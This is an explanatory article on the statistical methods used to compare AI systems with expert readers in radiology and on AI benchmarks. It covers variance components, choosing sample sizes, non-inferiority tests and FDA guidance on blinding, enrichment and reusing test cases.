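The radiologists have a higher AUC than the program (0.849 vs. 0.817). Treating the cases as fixed gives a standard error of 0.010 and a p-value of 0.012, so a researcher could report that radiologists significantly outperformed the program. Treating the cases as random raises the standard error to 0.032, as large as the difference in AUC, and the p-value to 0.32, so the difference is no longer significant.

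Chakraborty attributes the contrast between the AUC and the location scores to statistical power, because location adds information about how well a reader did. That is plausible, but the measures also differ in what they count as correct. The AUC gives full credit for a high rating on a woman with cancer even if the mark is in the wrong place, and the program marked the right place less often than the radiologists did. The radiologists could therefore be clearly better than the program at locating tumors but only slightly better at identifying which women have cancer.

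The two significant results are also only just significant. As in the MRI study, the conclusion depends on the figure of merit, with false-positive rates of 0.05 and 0.2 giving opposite answers.

A high p-value doesn't show that the program is as good as the radiologists, either. Hupse and colleagues described its sensitivity as comparable to that of human readers at the false-positive rate of 0.05, where their p-value was 0.17. In the reanalysis that treats cases as random, the interval for that comparison runs from a 16-point lead for the program to a 24-point lead for the radiologists, which is too wide to show that they are equal. To show that an AI is no worse than people, researchers have to choose a *non-inferiority margin* in advance. This is the largest shortfall they would still count as "no worse", and they then have to show that the plausible shortfalls are all smaller. With a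 margin of 0.05, the program would have failed this test on all four measures.

### Treating the AI's score as a constant

The program gives the same answers each time it reads the same mammograms, but its score of 0.592 would change with a new set. Chakraborty therefore warns against checking whether 0.592 falls inside a margin of error for the radiologists' average, even one that allows for both readers and cases.

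The size of the mistake can be worked out from his software output, which contains the components of Cov2:

$$\text{Cov2} = \underbrace{0.00122}_{\text{shared by radiologists}} + \underbrace{0.00337}_{\text{program's own variance}} - 2 \times \underbrace{0.00076}_{\text{shared by program and radiologist}} = 0.00307$$

The program's own variance is the largest component. It corresponds to a standard error of 0.058, about what one would expect for a reader who finds 59% of 80 cancers. The radiologists' average varies less because some of the chance variation in their individual results cancels out across the nine.

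Treating 0.592 as a constant removes the last two components. The standard error falls to $\sqrt{0.00122 + 0.00281/9} = 0.039$, and the p-value falls from 0.042 to about 0.003. Researchers make the same mistake with a benchmark when they put error bars on the human average but not on the model's score, which would also change with a different set of questions.

A CAD program may give slightly different output when it runs twice on the same images. Chakraborty ignores this variation, arguing that it is much smaller than the differences between radiologists. For a language model that picks its words partly at random, researchers would need to run the test several times to check whether its variation is also small.

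The program is a fixed reader in this analysis because it does not represent other programs. Chakraborty makes the same point about comparisons between two AI algorithms, which are not random samples from a population of algorithms.

### Copying the AI's ratings

In *A comparison between a deep convolutional neural network and radiologists* (2016), Kooi, Gubern-Merida and colleagues wanted to account for variation among cases as well as among readers. They gave a neural network and four radiologists 398 small regions cut from mammograms. Half contained a malignant lesion, and the other half were suspicious-looking regions that an older CAD program had picked out from normal mammograms. This design tests whether a reader can classify a suspicious region, but not whether the reader would have noticed it in a whole mammogram.

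The available software required every reader to rate every case with two imaging techniques. So the researchers entered the radiologists as four readers using technique 1, and the network's ratings four times, as four imaginary readers using technique 2. Nico Karssemeijer, who worked on both this study and Hupse's, told Chakraborty that he had asked several ROC experts whether this was valid. They thought it probably was, but weren't sure.

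Their guess was right as far as the p-value goes. When Chakraborty applied the trick to the data with nine radiologists, he got exactly the same test statistic, degrees of freedom and p-value as with the subtraction method. But the estimates of the separate sources of variation were wrong:

- The estimated variance of the reader effect was zero, as if all nine radiologists were equally able. In a two-technique model, this effect is the ability that a reader carries over from one technique to the other. The nine copies of the program all have the same score, so nothing can carry over.
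- The radiologists' real differences turned up in another term, for how differently each reader performs with the two techniques, at half their proper size.
- Cov2 came out at 0.00229, which is just the average of the radiologists' 0.00122 and the program's 0.00337.

The p-value is still correct because the two-technique formula doubles these averages again. But the calculation of how many readers and cases to recruit for a new study uses the components separately, so the doubling does not correct it. Chakraborty says never to use the copied ratings for that calculation.

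Kooi and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.87, and the radiologists averaged 0.84 (p = 0.253). The researchers concluded that the network performed on a par with experienced radiologists, but the analysis supports only the weaker claim that the study found no clear difference.

### What the test cannot fix

Researchers now use this kind of analysis beyond mammography. *Artificial Intelligence to Assess Dental Findings from Panoramic Radiographs* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI with four dentists on 118 X-rays, using the Obuchowski–Rockette method with Hillis's corrections and the jackknife. The AI's sensitivity for periapical radiolucencies, dark areas around the tip of a tooth's root, was 67.9 percentage points higher than the dentists' average (95% interval 54.0 to 81.9). Its specificity was non-inferior to theirs, with a margin of 5 percentage points.

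The gap is far too large to be chance, but its size is also suspicious. No AI can find more than 100% of the lesions, so the dentists must have found less than a third on average, although one of them was a root canal specialist with 15 years of experience. The reference standard was the consensus of four other dentists, so the readers may have been stricter than that panel about what to call a lesion.

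The threshold could also explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues chose the AI's threshold to favor sensitivity, while the dentists gave yes-or-no answers. Suppose a dentist finds 30% of the lesions with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. In the equal-width binormal model, the same dentist could find about 67% by accepting a false-positive rate 5 percentage points higher, the most the margin allows. A test for sampling error can't detect either problem.

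Some recent comparisons don't generalize to other readers. *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (2026) compared three board-certified radiologists, who had 5, 7 and 9 years of experience in mammography, with language models that accept images. It compared AUCs using a version of DeLong's method that allows for the similarity between a woman's two breasts. This method accounts for the uncertainty due to cases but treats each radiologist as a fixed reader.

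### Testing the program alone or with a radiologist

The FDA approved CAD programs for mammography as *second readers*, so they did not have to outperform radiologists to enter American clinics. The radiologist reads the images alone, then sees the regions the program has marked and can revise the decision. Developers have therefore concentrated on comparing radiologists with and without the program. When he wrote *Standalone CAD*, Chakraborty knew of only one study in breast cancer screening, by Hupse and colleagues, that had measured a program's standalone performance.

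Chakraborty thinks this approach may have set a low bar. The program isn't penalized for missing a cancer that the radiologist finds anyway, or for raising a false alarm that the radiologist ignores. The radiologists' variability also adds noise to the comparison, which presumably makes it harder for developers to tell whether they have improved the program. He considers standalone performance the most direct measure and suspects that the lack of an accepted way to test it held back research on CAD.

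Aided readers are still worth testing, because a program used as a second reader affects patients only through the radiologist's decisions, and its standalone score can't predict how radiologists will respond to it. In *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (2013), Hupse's group tested two ways of presenting a program's findings. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 cases in both modes. In one mode, the program outlined every region it had detected, without indicating how suspicious each one was. In the interactive mode, readers searched the images themselves and used the program to help interpret what they found.

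Without help, the readers' average score, a partial area under the LROC curve, was 0.57. The outlines made no difference, but interactive use raised the score to 0.62 (p = 0.009). A standalone test would have given the program the same score in either case, and a test of readers aided only by the outlines would have shown no benefit from the program.

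## Three readers on a chest X-ray benchmark: how many experts are needed

The study of nine radiologists had too few cases, whereas benchmarks for language models tend to have plenty of questions and very few experts. In *ReXVQA*, Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to turn radiologists' reports into about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays, but their reader study had three participants.

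All three readers were radiology residents, doctors still training in the specialty, and they answered questions on 200 randomly sampled cases. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, got 83.84% right, and the residents got 77.27%, 69.70% and 65.66%. These percentages match 166, 153, 138 and 130 correct answers out of 198, so the scoring apparently left out two cases. Pal and colleagues called this the first time AI had consistently surpassed expert readers of chest X-rays, and in several places they described the residents as radiologists.

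### What three residents can show

The simplest test treats the cases as fixed, so it concerns how other residents would do on the same questions. MedGemma leads the three residents by 6.6, 14.1 and 18.2 percentage points. The average lead is 13.0 points, with a standard deviation of 5.9:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{5.9}{\sqrt{3}} = 3.4, \qquad t = \frac{13.0}{3.4} = 3.8, \qquad p = 0.06$$

So a 13-point lead is not quite significant, even for residents. Its 95% interval runs from −2 to 28 points. With three residents, the test has only 2 degrees of freedom, and the lead has to reach 4.3 standard errors to be significant, instead of the usual 2 or so, because three people are very little evidence of how much residents vary. With nine residents, the same t statistic would give a p-value of 0.005.

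If the cases are treated as random too, the p-value would fall to about 0.03, even though the standard error would rise from 3.4 to 4.2 points. The new p-value and standard error are based on guessed correlations, because the paper does not give each resident's individual answers. The guess is that correct answers have a correlation of 0.4 between two residents and 0.3 between a resident and MedGemma, which makes Cov2, the covariance that comes from sharing the same cases, about 0.0006.

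This is a quirk of Hillis's formula for the degrees of freedom. The formula treats Cov2 as if it were known exactly, so a smaller part of the standard error now depends on the spread among three people. The degrees of freedom rise from 2 to 4.6, and the required lead falls from 4.3 standard errors to 2.6. But a claim about new residents and new questions can't be better supported than a claim about new residents alone. It seems safest to conclude that three readers leave the question open.

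The data support stronger conclusions about these three residents in particular. *McNemar's test* compares two readers using only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. The paper doesn't report how many such questions there were, but MedGemma missed 32 questions and the best resident missed 45, so there were at most 77. Dividing MedGemma's lead of 13 questions by the square root of 77 gives the test result least favorable to MedGemma.

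| Resident | MedGemma's lead, in questions | Most questions on which they can have differed | Highest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 13 | 77 | 0.14 |
| Second | 28 | 92 | 0.004 |
| Third | 36 | 100 | 0.0003 |

MedGemma therefore beat two of the residents convincingly, no matter how their mistakes overlapped with its own. Its lead over the average of the three is also statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.01 even in the worst case. The comparison with the best resident is less clear. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two would have differed on about 62 questions (p = 0.10). The result would be significant only if they differed on 44 or fewer, which is possible because a hard X-ray is probably hard for both.

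*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) makes only claims of this narrower kind. It compares each AI system with two readers separately, on 100 cases with a finding and 100 without, and computes its error bars by resampling only the patients. One reader had a specificity of 86% and the other 74%. The researchers were right not to merge the two into "the radiologist", because a system with a specificity of 80% would beat one reader and lose to the other.

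### More readers or more cases

Small groups are normal in radiology too. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* (Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies from 2005 to 2013 and found a median of six readers per study. About 69% had fewer than ten, although one had 258.

Whether a study needs more readers depends on where its uncertainty comes from. In the comparison of nine radiologists with a detection program, most of the uncertainty came from the cases. That study's variance components show how precise the comparison would have been with a different number of readers or cases.

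| Radiologists | Cases | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 0.063 |
| 9 | 200 | 0.058 |
| 30 | 200 | 0.056 |
| Unlimited | 200 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 400 | 0.046 |
| 9 | 400 | 0.041 |

Three radiologists reading 400 cases would have given a more precise answer than any number of radiologists reading 200.

The last two rows assume that the terms due to cases shrink in proportion to the number of cases, while the real differences between readers stay the same. For $J$ readers and $K$ cases, with components estimated from an earlier study of $K_0$ cases, the standard error is then

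$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_R^2}{J} + \frac{K_0}{K}\cdot\frac{\text{Var} + (J-1)\,\text{Cov2}}{J}}$$

Hillis and Schartz scale their error terms in the same way and report that the assumption held approximately in simulations. The rule also requires the new cases to resemble the old ones, so it no longer applies if a researcher doubles the test set by adding easy cases or changes the proportion of ill patients.

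Only the second term shrinks as cases are added. With enough cases, the standard error approaches $\sigma_R/\sqrt{J}$, and only more readers can reduce it further. This is usual for an AI benchmark with thousands of questions. In the chest X-ray study, the residents' true ability seems to have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, though this estimate is rough because it comes from three people. If the same three residents had answered all 41,007 questions in the private test set, the standard error would still be about 2.9 points.

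Small groups have a second disadvantage, because fewer degrees of freedom raise the threshold for statistical significance. The next table gives the gap needed for an 80% chance of a significant result when differences between readers are the only source of uncertainty. The last column converts this gap to percentage points, assuming the readers' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points.

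| Readers | Gap needed, in standard errors | Smallest gap the study can reliably detect, even with unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 | 16 points |
| 4 | 4.3 | 11 points |
| 6 | 3.5 | 7 points |
| 10 | 3.1 | 5 points |
| 20 | 3.0 | 3 points |

Three residents were therefore too few to reliably detect even a 13-point lead. Going from three to six readers cuts the smallest detectable gap by more than half, but going from ten to twenty reduces it by much less.

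Nancy Obuchowski published tables in 2000 that let radiology researchers look up how many cases they need for a given number of readers. The tables use quantities that a researcher can reasonably guess in advance, such as the average AUC, the gap between the best and worst reader, and how inconsistent a reader is from one session to the next. They also show that four readers are usually too few when readers vary a lot.

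### A worked sample-size calculation

A researcher with data from an earlier study can use the free program by Hillis and Schartz to estimate how large a new study should be. The researcher enters the variance components from the earlier study, the difference worth detecting and the desired *power* (the chance of detecting that difference if it exists), and the program lists the combinations of readers and cases that would be enough.

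Their example uses the MRI study of the aorta, in which five radiologists read 114 cases with two techniques. The inputs are:

- a variance of 0.00020 for how much the benefit of one technique over the other varies between readers ($\sigma_{TR}^2$)
- an error variance (Var) of 0.00080
- covariances of 0.00035 for one reader using both techniques (Cov1), 0.00034 for two readers using the same technique (Cov2) and 0.00024 for two readers using different techniques (Cov3)

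The program combines them into a signal-to-noise ratio, where $d$ is the difference to detect:

$$\lambda = \frac{J d^2/2}{\sigma_{TR}^2 + \frac{K_0}{K}\big[\text{Var} - \text{Cov1} + (J-1)(\text{Cov2} - \text{Cov3})\big]}$$

For seven readers, 148 cases and an AUC difference of 0.05, the noncentrality parameter is 0.00875 / 0.00104, or 8.4. With 29 degrees of freedom, this gives 80% power.

| Readers | Cases needed | Total readings with two techniques |
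|---|---|---|
| 5 | 213 | 2,130 |
| 6 | 170 | 2,040 |
| 7 | 148 | 2,072 |
| 8 | 134 | 2,144 |

In this range, a researcher can use fewer readers and more cases with almost no change in total reading time. But more cases can't make up for having very few readers. Even with unlimited cases, a study with three readers would have a power of only about 62%.

Narrower claims require fewer cases. Hillis and Schartz calculate that a study with five readers needs 126 cases instead of 213 if the conclusion concerns only those readers, and 166 if it concerns other readers on the same cases. A researcher who has already recruited too few readers may want to use these smaller numbers, but would have to limit the conclusion accordingly.

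Showing that an AI is "on a par" with experts doesn't take less data either. In the program, a non-inferiority test has essentially the same power as an ordinary test for a difference equal to the margin plus the new method's true advantage. If two methods are equally good, showing that the new one is worse by no more than a margin of 0.05 takes as many readers and cases as detecting a difference of 0.05.

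The program compares two techniques, so the earlier formula for one group of readers is the right one for a standalone AI. For the nine radiologists, that formula gives about 380 cases for an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.12, the size observed, but the study had 200. Detecting an advantage of 0.05 would take about 2,600 cases.

All of this depends on the pilot data. In *Power Estimation for Multireader ROC Methods*, Hillis, Obuchowski and Berbaum warn that the pilot study has to match the planned one in techniques, reader expertise and case selection. Variance components from residents may be badly wrong for senior specialists. Researchers without pilot data can enter guesses into the program instead. Using deliberately cautious guesses in one example, Hillis and Schartz calculate that six readers would need 172 cases to detect an AUC difference of 0.06. They would like authors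 to publish their variance components so that others can plan better, and complain that authors rarely do. AI developers could also help by releasing each expert's individual answers, which would have settled the question about the best resident too.

### Dividing the cases among readers

A fully crossed design makes the best use of a given number of readers and cases, but *Multi-reader ROC studies with split-plot designs* (2012) notes that it requires a lot of reading from each reader. Experts' time is often the scarcest resource, and there are two ways to save it.

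In a *split-plot* design, each reader gets a separate set of cases. In a *hybrid* design, which Hillis and Schartz call a mixed split-plot, each group of readers gets a separate set of cases, and everyone in the group reads all of them. The table compares what each design requires with eight readers, using the MRI data and the same target of 80% power. The first row comes from the program, and the other two are approximate calculations from its formulas.

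| Design | Cases per reader | Cases in total | Total readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | 134 | 134 | 2,144 |
| Hybrid, two groups of four readers | 93 | 186 | 1,490 |
| Split-plot, separate cases for each reader | 71 | 570 | 1,140 |

A second reading of the same case adds less information than a reading of a new case, because both readings of the same case are affected by that case's particular difficulty. Spreading the readers over more cases therefore yields more information per reading. Chen, Gong and Gallas (2018), in *Paired split-plot designs of multireader multicase studies*, showed mathematically that split-plot designs, in which each group of readers reads its own set of cases, can match the power of a fully crossed study with fewer readings. These designs need more cases with a verified diagnosis.

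Getting more verified cases can be hard in mammography, where verification may mean a biopsy or years of follow-up. It is much easier for a benchmark that already has thousands of questions with answers. The nine radiologists could still do 1,800 readings in total but cover more cases. If they formed three groups of three, and all three members of a group read the same 200 cases but each group had a different set, the standard error of their lead over the program would fall from 0.058 to 0.037. If each radiologist read a separate set of 200 cases, it would fall to 0.026.

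Dividing the cases makes it unfair to compare readers with one another, since one may get an easier batch. The comparison with an AI can still be fair if the AI answers every batch and the researcher compares each expert's score with the AI's on the same questions. The researcher should also assign the batches at random. These steps don't make up for a shortage of experts, because the term $\sigma_R^2/J$ is the same in every design.

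Using different people for each technique takes more readers. This design is natural for comparing residents with specialists, or people trained on one system with people trained on another. For the MRI data, Hillis and Schartz find that it requires ten readers per technique, 135 cases and 2,700 readings. The fully crossed study needs only eight readers in all, because each reader uses every technique and can be compared with himself or herself.

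### Yes-or-no answers and a future reader

Most of these methods were developed for AUCs, but benchmark answers are either right or wrong. The Obuchowski–Rockette method can handle percentages, but other methods are designed for binary answers. Lee and Lee (2026), in *MRMCbinary*, provide software for a method they published with Jang the same year. The method uses *conditional logistic regression*, which compares matched yes-or-no answers without estimating how hard each case is. For two techniques, its main test is equivalent to McNemar's test, and for more than two, to Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to several sets of answers.

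The software estimates sensitivity and specificity separately, and can test for differences between techniques, readers, or both. A researcher could presumably enter a standalone AI as another reader and compare each person with it. But the software handles only fully crossed studies, and it estimates an effect for each participating reader instead of treating the readers as a sample from a population. Its results therefore seem to apply only to those readers, much like the results of the McNemar tests on the three residents.

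*Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) attempts the harder task of predicting how often an AI would agree with a "future reader". The data record whether each of five pathologists marked a cell nucleus at each of 1,144 spots in breast-cancer images. The model estimates how much the five differ, then simulates new pathologists who differ to the same extent.

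When the pathologists worked without algorithmic suggestions, the AI agreed with them 55% of the time. Olayinka's estimate for a future reader ranged from 42% to 65%, depending on assumptions such as how closely the AI's decisions track those of people and what readers would have said about the areas they skipped. The five pathologists were not a random sample, and Olayinka acknowledges that treating them as typical of other qualified pathologists is an assumption. The images came from only five patients, so the conclusion does not extend to new patients. A more elaborate model can make these assumptions explicit, but it can't make up for having so few readers and patients.

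### Raters as the reference standard

Machine-learning researchers face a related choice when people's opinions are themselves the reference standard, as when raters judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. They can spread a fixed number of ratings over many items with a few raters each, or over fewer items with many raters each. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Forest vs Tree*, using real and simulated ratings. They found that more than ten raters per item generally worked best when disagreement mattered, and that 1,000 ratings in total were often enough.

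The best split between items and raters depends on the metric. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulations to see when a test could tell two models apart. When the metric was the average distance between a model's answers and the raters', the test needed at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items. When the metric was the number of items on which each model came closer, adding items helped more than adding raters. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that rankings of AI systems were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings per document on half as many documents.

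These results fit the pattern from radiology. A second rating of the same item adds little when the aim is to estimate an average over all items. But extra raters are worth paying for when measuring how far a model is from human opinion on each item, because one rating is a poor guide to that opinion.

Some of these calculations draw new raters for every item, so one rater's habits have little effect on the whole test. In practice, the same person usually rates many items, and a strict rater is strict on all of them. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for this, the best number of raters rises from 40 to 100 on DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 on a set of toxicity ratings. The Obuchowski–Rockette model includes the same effect as $\sigma_R^2$.

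## The FDA's rules for reader studies: blinding, order and case selection

Adding readers and cases reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct a bias that pushes every result the same way. A thousand radiologists who had seen the biopsy results would all score too well. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for makers of computer-aided detection (CAD) programs, sets out how to avoid such biases. The first version came out in 2012, and the FDA still listed the 2022 revision as final in July 2026.

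The advice is not binding, but for some of these programs US regulations require evidence that the program improves readers' performance. In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition to exempt several kinds of radiology AI from review before sale. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, the agency cited the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring devices after they go on the market.

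The guidance covers studies of doctors using a CAD program, not studies that compare doctors with a program. Normally the same doctors read cases with and without the program's marks. If the company intends the program as a second reader, the company can also compare one doctor plus the program with a pair of doctors. Most of the precautions still apply to comparisons between people and AI, because the same biases can distort them.

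### Choices to make in advance

The FDA recommends that a company write down its hypothesis, figure of merit, scoring rules, statistical analysis and criteria for success before the study begins. It also asks for a fallback analysis in case the data violate the assumptions of the first one. Without a plan set in advance, researchers can try several analyses and report the most favorable one. In the MRI study of the aorta, changing only the figure of merit changed whether the difference was significant.

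Running several studies creates the same temptation. *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies* (2019), by Gallas, Chen and colleagues, most of them FDA staff, compared digital with film mammography in five reader studies. Five independent tests at the customary cut-off of 0.05 have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm, so the team required a p-value below 0.01 in each. In one study, film's AUC was 0.047 higher, with a p-value of 0.047. If that study had been published alone and judged at 0.05, it would have been evidence that film was better.

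*STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, warns that studies without a specific hypothesis invite generous interpretation and "spin". Developers of language models have similar freedom when they choose the prompt, the number of attempts the model gets, the questions to exclude as faulty, and whether to compare the model with the average expert or the best one. They could make all of these choices before seeing any scores.

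The FDA sets no minimum number of readers or cases and asks companies to justify both. Gallas offers two rules of thumb. Researchers need at least three readers per case to estimate how much readers differ, and at least 20 cases with the disease and 20 without per reader to estimate each reader's performance. These are minimums, and three readers were too few for the chest X-ray benchmark. *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* reports that, for breast imaging AI approved in the US, reader studies used 274 images on average and standalone tests used 1,411.

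A large sample can still be skewed. The FDA wants the readers to resemble the doctors who will use the program, and warns that a few readers from one clinic may not represent them. For cases, it suggests taking consecutive eligible patients from each hospital, which stops researchers from leaving out awkward cases. The cases should also be independent of those used to develop the program.

The FDA also does not recommend adding cases to the test set based on how the program performs on them. A language-model benchmark can break this rule in a way that favors people. If its builders keep only the questions that an existing model gets wrong, that model scores zero by construction, and models with similar weaknesses also score lower than they would on an unfiltered set. People's scores probably fall less, since people tend to make different mistakes.

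### Who decides the right answer

The reference standard may come from a biopsy, a follow-up examination, another device or a panel of doctors. If it comes from doctors, the FDA asks how many there were, how qualified they were, what instructions they had and how the company handled their disagreements. Panel members should not also be readers in the study, because their readings would be scored partly against their own judgments. For the same reason, people who wrote or checked a benchmark's questions should not take part in its human baseline.

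Missing diagnoses can distort a study's results as much as wrong ones. Suppose 100 women have cancer and a radiologist flags 80 of them. If the researchers verify the diagnosis of every flagged woman but only a tenth of the others, they will learn of about 2 of the 20 missed cancers. The radiologist's sensitivity will appear to be 80 out of 82, or 98%, when it is really 80%. The FDA calls this *verification bias*.

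When the correct answers to the cases are uncertain, the FDA wants confidence intervals to reflect that uncertainty as well as the variation between readers and between cases. The standard MRMC formulas account only for readers and cases. One way to include uncertainty about the answers would be to randomly resample the members of the panel that set them many times, and rescore everybody against each resampled panel's answers.

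### What readers are allowed to know

Blinding means withholding information that could bias a judgement. The FDA has no separate rule on it, but several of its recommendations depend on it. Above all, readers must not know the correct diagnosis, since a radiologist who knows that a woman had cancer is more likely to find something suspicious on her mammogram. Readers also must not see one another's answers, because if a junior radiologist copies a senior one, a study with two readers contains only one independent opinion. They must not see the program's output until they have given an unaided opinion, because the study needs that opinion to compare with the aided one.

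Whether to show readers the clinical history is a harder choice, because doctors normally have it. Gallas and colleagues hid the women's age and history and showed only the current mammograms, although the radiologists in the clinical trial that supplied the images could also see earlier ones. Withholding such details makes it easier to attribute the result to the image alone. But *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* points out that some tests need additional information to be interpreted correctly.

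*Methodological Deficits in Diagnostic Research Using '-Omics' Technologies* describes a case of "over blinding". In a study of a genetic test that identifies where a tumor started, the people interpreting the results did not know the patient's sex or what the tumor looked like under the microscope, both of which a clinician would have known.

A human baseline can go wrong in the same way. Chemists who normally look things up will score below their working level without the internet. Such a test is fair for comparing what people and a model know unaided, but not for comparing the model with chemists at work. Graders who compare human answers with the AI's should not know which is which.

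### How enrichment changes readers' behavior

Enrichment means adding positive or difficult cases to a test set so that they are more common than in practice. Gallas and colleagues used a clinical trial in which 0.8% of the women with dense breasts had cancer. At that rate, a study that needed 100 cancers would have to recruit about 12,500 such women without enrichment. The FDA allows enrichment but warns of *context bias*, in which readers notice that disease is common in the test and change how they read.

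Gallas and colleagues measured this by varying the share of women with cancer. Each study had 20 radiologists, who knew roughly how common cancer was in their set. These are the results for digital mammograms in the three studies with an ordinary mix of healthy women:

| Women with cancer | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 68% | 61% | 0.70 |
| 27% | 72% | 59% | 0.72 |
| 46% | 75% | 53% | 0.71 |

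As the share of women with cancer rose, the radiologists found a larger share of the cancers and raised more false alarms, but their ability to tell women with cancer from healthy women barely changed. Each increase was small compared with the standard errors of about 4 percentage points, and the researchers did not formally test the trend. But the same pattern appeared with film mammograms and in the other two studies, where all or nearly all the healthy women had suspicious-looking mammograms.

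A shift in this direction makes sense for a reader who weighs costs. If $p$ is the share of women with cancer, and $C_{FP}$ and $C_{FN}$ are the costs of a false alarm and a missed cancer, the best policy is to recall a woman when

$$\frac{P(\text{image} \mid \text{cancer})}{P(\text{image} \mid \text{healthy})} > \frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}$$

The factor $(1-p)/p$ is 124 when 0.8% of women have cancer and 1.2 when 46% do, so the evidence needed for a recall is about 100 times weaker in the most enriched study than in the clinic. The radiologists adapted far less than this rule implies and seem to have kept most of their usual habits. In the equal-width binormal model, the ideal threshold moves by about 2.5 standard deviations between the first and last rows of the table, while the radiologists' threshold moved by about 0.2.

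The gap between the laboratory and the clinic was larger. In the original trial, radiologists reading digital mammograms of dense breasts had a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 91%. Enrichment can't account for all of the difference, because the trial's radiologists were also making decisions about real patients, could consult earlier mammograms, and read images that had been processed differently. The trial had found digital mammography clearly better than film for these women, with AUCs of 0.78 and 0.68, but none of the five reader studies reproduced that advantage. Gallas and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the image processing and to differences in the statistical analysis.

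*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) compared how radiologists read the same mammograms when cancer was rare and when it was common. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work. The cancers were identical, so their difficulty can't explain the result, but the radiologists may also have paid closer attention in the separate session.

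A CAD program with a fixed threshold does not adapt to the test in this way. If its specificity were 80% on any mix of patients, it would raise about half as many false alarms as the radiologists in the enriched studies, but about twice as many as those in the clinical trial. The claim that it is "more specific than radiologists" would therefore be true only in the enriched studies.

Comparing AUCs avoids most of this problem, since prevalence changed them by no more than 0.02. But AUCs still depend on how difficult the cases are. The AUC for digital mammograms fell to between 0.63 and 0.65 when the healthy cases looked suspicious. Cases that are hard for people may not be hard for a program, so a test set full of them can favor the program even when researchers compare AUCs.

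The share of flagged women who have cancer depends even more on how common cancer is among the women studied. At 75% sensitivity and 53% specificity, that share is 57% in the most enriched study and would be 1.3% in the trial population.

Yes-or-no tests can distort prevalence, the share of cases where the correct answer is yes, which isn't a concern for multiple-choice questions with one correct option. If half the code samples in a test contain deliberate sabotage, human reviewers will probably flag more of them than they would in ordinary work, where sabotage is rare. Not telling reviewers the proportion might help, but in 2012 there was little evidence either way. *Systematic review* (2012), a survey of bias in imaging research, found only three studies of prevalence and none on concealing it.

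### Reusing test cases

A company that tests a program, improves it and tests it again on the same cases can tune it to those cases without training on them. Suppose a company tries 20 versions on 200 cases, and each version has a true accuracy of 80%. Each version's score has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so the best version will typically score about 85% if the versions' mistakes are unrelated. If the mistakes have a correlation of 0.6, it will still score about 83%.

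The FDA encourages companies to use new cases whenever the algorithm has changed. If only the appearance of the marks has changed, new readers who don't know the earlier results may be enough. Companies that reuse cases should draw them at random from a larger, growing collection and limit how often each one appears. They should also log every use, including tests they don't report, and keep a "firewall" so that the developers see only summary results. The FDA wants separate results for new and reused cases, since a higher score on the reused ones may mean the algorithm was tuned to them.

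For language models, the greater worry is usually *contamination*, meaning that benchmark questions or answers have entered the training data, perhaps because somebody posted them online. Contamination can inflate scores far more than tuning can, because the model may have memorized the answers. A firewall inside the company doesn't help once the questions are public, but benchmark builders can still borrow the FDA's other controls by keeping questions private, limiting the number of attempts and adding new questions regularly.

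They can also compare a model's scores on old and new questions. If it does worse on the new ones, it may have memorized the old ones, or the new ones may be harder. A human baseline on both sets helps to separate these explanations. If people who have seen neither set do equally well on both, the model's drop is less likely to be due to harder questions.

The FDA recommends new readers for each study that reuses cases, because people can learn a test set just as AI models can. An expert who has already taken a benchmark, or read a discussion of its questions, no longer provides a clean baseline.

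### Order and memory

A reader who judges the same case with and without a program may remember it the second time. In one of the two designs the FDA describes, the *sequential* design, the reader gives an opinion, sees the program's marks and can immediately revise it. This keeps the reader's day-to-day inconsistency out of the comparison, but the aided opinion benefits from extra time. Readers may also be careless the first time because they expect a second look. To discourage this, researchers can withhold the second look on randomly chosen cases and reveal which ones only after the first opinion.

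In a *crossover* design, the reader sees half the cases with the program and half without it, then swaps the halves in a later session. Suppose the program improves a reader's score by $d$, and practice adds $s$ to every score in the second session. Cases read with the program in the second session show an apparent benefit of $d + s$, and cases read with it in the first show $d - s$. The average is $d$, so the effect of practice cancels out. The FDA also recommends randomizing readers, cases and reading conditions so that, for example, readers are not always tired when they reach the same cases.

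Sessions should be at least four weeks apart. Gallas and colleagues' shortest gap was 27 days, one day under that minimum, and their median was about seven weeks. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* considers seven weeks adequate and also recommends showing the images in a different random order each time. *Bringing light to the reading room*, a study of brain scans, allowed more than six months because earlier research had found that readers clearly recognized images after a short gap. Yet *Systematic review* found no evidence in the available research that memory had affected study results. Both findings may hold because readers can recognize an image without remembering their verdict on it.

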